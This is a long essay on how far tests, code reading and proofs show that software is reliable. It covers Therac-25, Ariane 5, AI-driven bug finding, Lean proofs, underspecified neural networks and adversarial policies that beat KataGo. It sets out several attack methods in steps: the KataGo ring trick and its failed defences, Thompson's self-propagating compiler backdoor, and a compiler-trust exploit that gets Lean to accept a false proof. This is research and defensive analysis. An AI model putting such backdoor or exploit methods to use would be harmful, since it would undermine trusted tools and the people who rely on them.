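Six of the 27 programs never failed. The other 21 failed between 2 and 9,656 times each, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Passing the 200 acceptance tests supports an upper bound of about 1.5% on a program's failure rate, and even the worst program failed less often than that. But passing did not justify the claim that a program had no faults. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 21 programs that failed.

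Counting faults would have been a poor way to rank the programs. The program with seven faults, the most of any, failed 883 times, while one with three faults failed 9,656 times.

Some faults were crude. In one program, a line that should have used the coordinates of three points took one coordinate from the wrong point. Knight and Leveson were surprised that this mistake caused only 1,297 failures in a million runs, given how heavily the programs relied on such data. One likely reason is that they checked only yes-or-no results, and a wrong number often leads to the same answer as the right one. A program with this failure rate has about a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests.

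The experiment mainly tested whether the programs failed independently. Some engineers hoped to make systems more reliable by running several separately written versions and accepting the majority's answer. This works best if one version's failure on an input makes the others no more likely to fail on it. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but the actual number was 1,255.

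| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Students who had never discussed the problem made the same mistakes, even at different universities. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. That is valid in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had to use an angle to check whether three points lay on a straight line, but remembered only one of the two arrangements it can indicate.

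About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may catch one programmer's slip more easily than a misunderstanding shared by several. In either case, a tester who uses a second program as the oracle, the source of correct answers, could miss a fault that both programs share.

The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions inexpensive to write, as Shape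 of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. Versions from the same model might well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, though the 1986 data are not enough to tell.

### The Therac-25

A program can also have a good record because something around it keeps its faults from doing harm. If engineers move the program or change its surroundings, they may lose that protection without knowing they had it.

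The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine sold by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which stopped the beam from turning on unless the machine was set up safely. AECL reused some of the older software in the Therac-25 but left out many of the interlocks and relied on software instead.

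The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment used an electron beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. The beam hit a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter then spread them out and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The strong beam could hit the patient directly if it came on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

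*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where the Therac-25 had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. In March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and quickly pressed return through the remaining entries. One part of the program had already set up the beam for X-rays and did not register the correction, but another part registered it and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

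The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000, and he died five months after the accident. The display showed an underdose because the beam had overwhelmed the machine's sensors. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient, who died the following month.

After the first accident, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the error depended on how fast she typed. He had to practise before he could reproduce it reliably. Operators type faster with experience, so the way they used the machine had been changing even though the program had not. Two years of treatments by operators who were still learning were therefore poor evidence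 of how the program would behave with an expert typist.

The Therac-20 turned out to have the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that its fuses blew up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then stopped blowing for months. After the accidents in Tyler, he traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The software failed in the same way as it later did in the Therac-25, but separate circuits kept the beam off.

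The Therac-20's record was evidence that the whole machine, including its interlocks, did not overdose patients, but not that the software would be safe without the interlocks. The software's record looked clean because it was based on injuries to patients, and nobody had thought to count the blown fuses as software failures.

The Therac-25's record was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Nancy Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, a chapter of her book *Safeware*, that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. A run of 30,000 treatments without a failure would support an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the chance of failure per treatment, if those treatments were typical of later use. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a reason. It left out any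 remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

AECL also treated the lack of known accidents as evidence that new reports were mistaken. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked whether the machine could have burned a patient, the company replied in February 1986 that it could not have, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then the machine had already overdosed patients in Georgia and Ontario. When AECL dismissed a report, it did not count the incident as an accident, which made the next report easier to dismiss.

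AECL eventually added hardware interlocks. Its engineers had inspected the software controlling two critical functions and found no errors, but according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the code was too complex for the inspection to give them much confidence. Leveson warned in a 2017 retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

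### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance depended on an inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's movements. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

One function in that software aligned the instruments before launch. It was useless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds so that an Ariane 4 crew could restart the countdown quickly after a last-minute halt. Crews had needed this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) suggests that the engineers kept the function because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

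The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such a conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed each of those three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were right about this value, one of the three, on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit.

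The rocket did not need the result in flight, so the error could have been harmless. But as a safety measure, the specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any error of this kind, on the assumption that the hardware had broken and an identical backup would take over. The backup ran the same software on the same data, and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, which led to the loss of the rocket.

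Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the unit would keep working on Ariane 4, but they gave no evidence about how it would handle Ariane 5's trajectory, and a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have helped. One could even argue that the unprotected conversion was not a fault on Ariane 4, since the value could not reach the limit there, and became one only when the engineers moved the software to the new rocket. Either way, one would expect a clean record on Ariane 4.

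Testing could have caught the problem. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on the ground with the trajectory data from the flight, and it failed in the same way. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the suppliers tested the unit without it. In simulations of complete flights, engineers replaced the real units with software that imitated them, partly because they considered the units fully tested already. The Board criticised the view that software is correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming the opposite.

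## What does reading a program reveal, and what does it miss?

Ariane 4's flights could not show how the guidance software would behave on Ariane 5, but an engineer could have predicted the failure before launch by comparing the limit on the unprotected number with the new rocket's trajectory.

Someone who reads a program can draw conclusions about inputs that nobody has tried. A reader who knows the calendar can see that the date-counting program's leap-year rule is right from 1901 to 2099 and wrong in 2100. If the rest of the program is sound, it will be correct for all roughly 2.6 billion pairs of dates in that period.

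Reading can also show why a program failed. A tester might notice that a 99-year lease comes out a day too long without knowing why, but someone who reads the code can find the line responsible.

Reading also helps when someone repairs the fault. Suppose the programmer changes the line so that no century year is a leap year. The program now calculates the lease correctly, so a tester who repeats the failed case will think the fault is fixed. But century years divisible by 400 do have a leap day, so the repaired program miscounts any period that includes the end of February 2000. A reader who knows the calendar can see this from the changed line alone.

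Few faults are this easy to see. Researchers have tested how well people can read ordinary programs by giving them programs with known faults and counting how many they find.

### Readers against testers

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, reported an experiment with 32 professional programmers, from NASA and a company that worked with it, and 42 advanced students. A journal published their results in 1987. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program:

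- **Code reading.** The reader had the specification and the source code but never ran the program. He worked out what each small piece did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification.
- **Functional testing.** The tester had the specification and could run the program, but could not see the code. This is black-box testing.
- **Structural testing.** The tester read the code and wrote tests that would run every statement in it. Only then did he get the specification, to check the outputs against.

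Basili and Selby used four programs, each between 145 and 365 lines long, with 34 faults in total. The original programmers had made at least 19 of these by accident, and Basili and Selby added some of the others. The code had no comments, which made it harder to read.

The professionals did best by reading:

| Method | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 |
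| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 |

This surprised the professionals, who had mostly used functional testing in their own work and believed it was the most effective method. In one group of students, code reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse. The other group showed no significant difference between the methods.

A reader can have an advantage over a tester, as one fault in a text-formatting program shows. The program filled its empty input buffer with the letter z, and took a z at the start of the buffer to mean that it had not read anything yet. It therefore ignored any line of text that began with z. Nothing in the specification would lead a tester to try such a line, but a reader comes across the z in the code. FFmpeg's programmers made the same kind of mistake with their marker for an empty position.

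Testers also overlooked failures that their own tests produced. On average, their tests exposed 68% of the faults, but the testers noticed only about 70% of those. The professionals' tests ran 97% of the statements on average, and the share of statements a test ran was unrelated to how many faults the tester found.

The code readers had a better idea than the functional testers of how well they had done, which matters to anyone deciding when to stop looking for faults. Basili and Selby asked the professionals what percentage of the faults they had found. The code readers' estimates followed the true figures fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match), but the functional testers' estimates had no significant relation to the true figures.

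Reading was better than functional testing at finding some kinds of fault and worse at finding others. Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program is written on a wrong assumption about another, while functional testers found less than a third. But functional testers found about two thirds of the faults that made the program follow the wrong path through its code, and readers found fewer than half.

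Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) got different results in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*. They ran a similar experiment eight times with students in Spain and Uruguay, using three short programs with seven faults each. Functional testing was 79% effective and a form of structural testing 78%, but code reading, which they included in six of the runs, was 47% effective.

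Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Juristo and her colleagues gave testers credit for writing a test that would expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the failure, but readers had to report the fault itself. If these testers had overlooked as many failures as Basili and Selby's did, their 79% would fall to about 55%, not far above the readers' 47%. The students also had less experience than the NASA programmers, and reading code may take more practice than testing it. The readers did much better on one program than on the other two, and the researchers could not explain why.

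The two experiments don't settle which method is better, but in both, careful readers missed many faults. Across all of Basili and Selby's participants, code readers found 54% of the faults, even though the programs were short enough to print on a few pages.

### Reading by machine

People get tired of reading code, and few organisations can pay someone to read the same file a hundred times. Language models have made repeated reading affordable. Carlini and colleagues gave Anthropic's model a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a security flaw. They started many copies of the model, each on a different file, beginning with the files most likely to contain flaws. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and then ran the program to check.

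They ran this procedure about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The runs turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

A model can report flaws that don't exist, so people have to check its findings. By May 2026, Anthropic had used a model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these 6,202 reports. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them, so the model had exaggerated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. In an earlier set of 198 reports,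 Carlini and colleagues had found that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

Outsiders could check only some of this. The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details. Anthropic's reason was that most of the flaws had no fix yet, so publishing them would help attackers. Fixing them has been slow. About five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which programmers had fixed 202.

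The review figures show how often the model is right when it reports a flaw, but not how many flaws it misses. Basili and Selby could calculate what their readers had missed because they had a list of the faults, but nobody has such a list for OpenBSD.

Programmers had already used several AI tools to examine curl, a widely used program for transferring data, before Mythos, a newer model, was tried on it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This short list of findings could mean either that curl has very few flaws left or that Mythos misses the same ones as the older tools.

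Epoch AI also doubted how much better the new model was at finding flaws in practice. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws made public in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the rise may have come from people using models to read more code rather than from the new model being better at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought the clearer improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, both of which save reviewers' time.

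### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, programmers released emergency fixes for two flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. Attackers could use the flaws to run their own code on a web server without logging in. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz as saying the underlying flaws had been there for decades.

When PHP ran out of memory, it stopped what it was doing and jumped straight to its clean-up code. If it had been halfway through building a data structure, the clean-up code treated the unfinished structure as complete. Ordinary visitors to a website would rarely trigger this at a harmful moment, but an attacker could do so by sending carefully chosen requests.

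A researcher at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the PHP bug in August, during an audit that OpenAI had paid for, as Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports. Wiz found it independently using models from Google and OpenAI, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026).

However, people had already noticed the weakness. Calif's chief executive said that experts had pointed out this type of bug decades earlier but dismissed it as too hard to exploit. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the issue for two years but didn't see it as urgent. They had read the code correctly but misjudged what someone could do with it.

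Within two days of the fixes, the PHP project announced a related flaw that remained in the repaired versions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. A Calif researcher cautioned that no model finds every bug when someone simply asks it to look.

### What a proof covers

A proof is the strongest form of inspection because it can cover every input at once. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time, and we want to prove that after it has added k numbers, the total is k(k + 1)/2.

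This is true at the start, when k and the total are both 0. If it is true after k numbers, the program next adds k + 1, and the new total is

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

which is the same formula with k + 1 in place of k. So the formula is true after one number, therefore after two, and so on for any n. No amount of testing could establish that.

Yet on many computers this program will fail when n reaches 65,536. The correct total is then 2,147,516,416, and a common format for whole numbers, which uses 32 bits including one for the sign, can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. The proof is valid, but it applies to whole numbers that can grow without limit, which this format can't represent.

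Professionals have made the same mistake. In the 1980s Jon Bentley published a short program to find an entry in a sorted list, with a proof that it was correct. The program finds the middle of the list by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the result. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the sum becomes too large if the list has more than about a billion entries, a fault that had been in the version he wrote for Java for nine years.

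People also make mistakes in proofs. The text formatter in Basili and Selby's experiment descends from a program that Peter Naur published in 1969 with an argument that it was correct. A reviewer soon noticed that it usually printed a stray blank before the first word. Ralph London then found three more faults, corrected them, and gave a formal proof of his new version. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found three faults that London had missed.

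To avoid such slips, programmers can write a proof in a language that lets a computer check it. Lean, one of the best-known systems for this, is both a programming language and a proof checker. A small part of it, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic.

### The case of lean-zip

Lean-zip is a program that compresses and decompresses files. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back.

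In the April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes described an attempt to break the program. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent he used, a version of Claude, would not learn that the code had been proved correct and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, feeding the program 105,823,818 inputs. It also wrote 48 files itself, based on known attacks on similar software.

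The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, though programs that do this job in older languages have had such faults for decades. It did not know about the proofs, but it judged the code to be among the safest of its kind that it had analysed.

But it did find two faults elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's code for reading the headers of ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about that code. A ZIP file's header contains the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a header listing several billion gigabytes of data could therefore make lean-zip run out of memory and crash.

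The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. It computes this sum in 64 bits, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the result wraps around to 23. The runtime would then reserve only 23 bytes, and the program could write far more data than they can hold. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and Lean's developers prepared a fix.

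Neither fault contradicts the theorem, because the proof didn't cover the header code and assumed that the runtime worked correctly. An earlier study, published in 2011, had a similar result. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, on millions of random programs. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong translations by the proved parts of one compiler, CompCert, though they did find faults in its unproved parts. Proofs seem to work very well where people apply them, so an inspector should ask exactly which parts a proof covers.

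### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Proof checkers are programs too, and can have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean would accept a bogus proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. The genuine Lean proof, which Anthropic had announced, takes 13 million lines.

The trick used a function that extracts a piece of a text string. Lean has two versions of this function, a logical definition used in proofs and compiled code that runs faster, and they should always agree. But when asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original text. Trail of Bits used one version to prove that the piece was empty and the other to prove that it wasn't. In ordinary logic, anything can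 be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The error came from outside the kernel. The false proof used an optional feature that lets Lean accept the result of running compiled code, which means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. A careful reader could have caught this by having Lean list the proof's assumptions, which included trust in the compiler.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days later. Trail of Bits advised anyone who receives a proof from someone else to follow Lean's guidance on validating it. It also said more work was needed, for instance on alternative kernels, to prevent people from getting false proofs accepted by exploiting faults in proof checkers.

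### Proving the wrong thing

A proof compares a program with its specification, so it can't reveal that the specification is wrong. If a specification counted every fourth year as a leap year, the faulty date program would meet it. Ariane 5's guidance unit shut down after an error, as its specification required.

A specification can also be correct but leave out something important. The lean-zip theorem about getting the original data back is useful, but a program that copied every file unchanged, without compressing anything, would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover files from another program or an attacker. Other theorems can fill such gaps, but someone has to think of them.

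For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the specification. We could prove that a program never recommends more than a certain dose of an antibiotic. But to prove that it recommends the best antibiotic, we would need an exact statement of what makes an antibiotic best for each patient, and MYCIN's judges disagreed about that.

### Why no tool can check every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This rules out a tool that could read any program and always report correctly whether it has a given fault.

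A tool that could always tell whether a program will ever print a wrong date could also be used to tell whether any program finishes. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints a wrong date. The new program prints a wrong date if and only if P finishes, so running the tool on the new program would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so no such tool can exist.

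Useful tools are still possible under Rice's theorem. People can prove things about particular programs, as they did for lean-zip, and a tool may work well if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory, and a real computer has a finite number of possible states. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, far too many to check one by one. In practice, any automatic tool used on all kinds of programs will miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes fail to give an answer.

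### When the source code is not what runs

People usually inspect source code, but the computer runs the compiler's translation of it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how someone could exploit this:

1. He changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it secretly adds a password of his own.
2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could see this change. So he adds another: whenever the compiler translates a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes.
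3. He translates the altered compiler once, and then restores the original source code.

The source code of the compiler and the password program is now clean, but his password still works because each new compiler inherits the changes from the one that compiled it. Reading every line of both programs' source code would not reveal those changes.

David Wheeler later developed a way to detect this. The inspector translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden trick, the second translation should be an exact copy of that compiler, provided that translation always gives the same output for the same input. The method works as long as the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. The inspector has to run the compilers, because reading them is not enough.

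### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more general objection in his 1988 article *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof can show what a program would do on an abstract machine that follows certain rules, but only observation can show whether a physical computer follows them. So no proof can guarantee what a real computer will do.

The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them, including Victor Basili and Nancy Leveson, signed a letter protesting that Fetzer had misrepresented the field and that the journal should not have published him. His critics had a fair point, since people who prove programs correct generally know that hardware can fail, and a proof can still remove most of the doubt about a program. But Fetzer was right that even a proved program's competence remains partly an empirical matter, as Moor would have expected.

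A few years later, in 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered a flaw in Intel's new Pentium chip when a computer using it and an older machine gave different results for the same calculation. The chip divided some numbers incorrectly because a few entries were missing from a table in its circuits. Intel estimated that this would affect about one in nine billion random divisions. Proving Nicely's program correct would not have revealed the error, because the fault was in the chip.

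Chipmakers have since used proofs to check their division circuits. These proofs replace one assumption with another, that the factory makes each chip according to its design.

### Why people still run the program

Moor remarked in 1979 that someone who has read a large program carefully may still be uncertain how it will behave. Part of the reason is that a reader can follow one function at a time, but the behaviour of a large program depends on how thousands of them interact and on the order in which things happen. The Therac-25's fatal error depended on how quickly an operator typed. A reader who had found the fault in the code would still not have known how fast experienced operators type.

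Someone who reads a program also has to rely on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware, the specification and the users. Running the program tests all of these together, including the ones the reader never thought to question. Donald Knuth, a very careful programmer, warned a colleague in 1977 to beware of bugs in code he had sent, because he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

Running a program won't show that all of these beliefs are true, since a Pentium could do billions of divisions before making a mistake. But a proof can change which tests are worth running. The lean-zip theorem makes it pointless to keep compressing and decompressing small files to see whether a mistake in the compression method alters one. A tester can spend that time on damaged files, files from other programs, and machines with very little memory.

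## Where do faults hide in a program that was trained rather than written?

When a written program fails, a programmer can usually find the line responsible, such as the one that makes 2100 a leap year. A neural network has no such line. It turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers called weights. A large network has billions of weights, which are set during training by an ordinary program rather than chosen one by one by a person. The program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones for many examples and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the errors.

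Programmers write that training program, and it can have ordinary bugs. But even when the program has no bugs and every training example is correct, training can produce a network that gives wrong answers. Suppose a company trains a network to count the days between two dates, using examples from 1901 to 2099. A network that treats every fourth year as a leap year will get all the examples right but miscount any period that spans the end of February 2100, because 2100 is not a leap year.

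A fault in a trained program is a rule that fits the training and test data but gives wrong answers elsewhere. Nobody wrote this rule down, and "rule" here loosely means a regular way in which the network's outputs depend on its inputs.

It can also be hard to define a wrong answer. People often train networks for tasks they can't fully specify, such as recognising a tumour on an X-ray, so the training examples take the place of a specification. For inputs unlike those examples, someone still has to decide what the right answer is.

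### Many rules with the same score

Developers usually test a network on examples kept out of its training. This guards against a network that has merely memorised its answers, but the test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. If a network is trained to identify leap years and all the examples fall between 1901 and 2099, it can pass the test by treating every fourth year as a leap year, even though the real calendar has exceptions.

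D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-back examples. One of their illustrations is a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the result of this subtraction. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The early curves look the same, but according to the model about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues obtained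 forecasts of the peak that differed by orders of magnitude. Which forecast came out depended on the arbitrary value from which the fitting procedure started.

They found the same problem in real data, with scores that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from their DNA. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a score can use almost any one variant from each cluster. The researchers built 1,000 scores using different choices of variants. The scores did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A score's accuracy in the first group was only weakly correlated with its accuracy in the second (0.135).

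With neural networks, the arbitrary choice can be as small as the random numbers used in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in these numbers, and all scored close to 75.9% on the standard test. In each field they studied, they found that near-identical models could behave differently on "stress tests", which check how a model handles a change that matters in practice.

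Sometimes the training data support the wrong rule. Doctors may draw in ink around a mole they think is cancerous, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink. Training it again with different random numbers would probably not have helped, because the ink did predict cancer in those photographs.

A tester can look for faults by retraining a network several times and comparing the copies on new inputs. If the training data fit several rules, the copies may disagree, which shows that at least one of them is wrong. If the data favour the wrong rule, the copies will tend to make the same mistake, much as students did when they worked separately on the missile-interception program.

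Language models can also be right for the wrong reason. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 talk by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes an experiment in which her group gave puzzles about coloured grids to people and to three leading models of the time. The group asked for both the solution and the rule behind it. When people solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. A tester who counted only correct grids would have missed this difference. The models received the colours as code numbers, and their rules sometimes relied on the sizes of those numbers, which had nothing to do with the puzzle. A stated rule is itself only an output, but the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they produced.

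To design harder tests, a tester has to know what the existing ones leave out. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity to sort the questions in ten benchmarks by the concepts they involve. They found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that none of the benchmarks covered, including some legal ones. They also cite a mathematics benchmark on which the overall score was 54%, but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

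### Circular groups in Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and far better than any human player.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new opponent, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

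The new opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Letting KataGo look further ahead helped only a little:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games played | Games KataGo lost |
|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
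| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo already plays much better than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions. Examining 10 million takes more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

Amateurs could beat the opponent at Go, but people could copy its trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program online, with no help from a computer. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to be practically certain of beating anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

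Moor wanted Samuel's checkers program to play a variety of opponents before he would call it competent. By ordinary standards KataGo had done that, since many amateurs and professionals had used it from 2019 on. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited this weakness. But those people were presumably trying to play good Go, and a thousand more like them might not have found it either. KataGo had not faced an opponent that ignored good play and looked only for its mistakes.

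KataGo's record is still good evidence that it will beat almost anyone who plays in the usual way. Publishing the trick didn't change the program, but KataGo may now face opponents who have read the paper, and its record is poor evidence of how it will do against them.

A harder test revealed this fault. Wang and colleagues then inspected the network by comparing its internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. A few parts of one layer responded very differently, which gave them a place to look but did not explain the fault.

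KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023 the original opponent lost all 50 games against an updated KataGo. After more training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same version, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

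- KataGo's developers continued their special training until May 2024. A new opponent still won 56% of its games with the ring trick, although KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at 512 positions per move, with a new trick that got KataGo to give away two stones.
- The researchers alternately trained an opponent to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat that opponent, for nine rounds. A fresh opponent then won 81% of its games against the final version, after less than 5% as much training. Its success fell to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions instead of 512, but the last opponent from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536.
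- They trained a Go program with a different type of neural network. A new opponent beat it in 78% of games, again at 65,536 positions per move.

The new type of network has the same weakness, which counts against one explanation of the fault. KataGo's developer had suggested that networks of the older type judge a group piece by piece and so might misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training method. A program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that reasons differently, so it may never explore the positions such an opponent would create.

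The researchers found it easy to defend against any fixed opponent, but this was like fixing the date program only for the one lease that exposed the bug. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and what lay inside them, and people found them all easy to handle. The extra training made KataGo harder to beat, but evidently didn't teach it to recognize in general when a ring is in danger.

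### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the most accurate program was a neural network, which scored 0.86 on one set of records, where guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the results, scored 0.77. The researchers chose logistic regression because they considered the network too risky for real patients.

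A third program, which expressed what it learned as readable rules, had alarmed them. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that followed the rule might send them home without that treatment.

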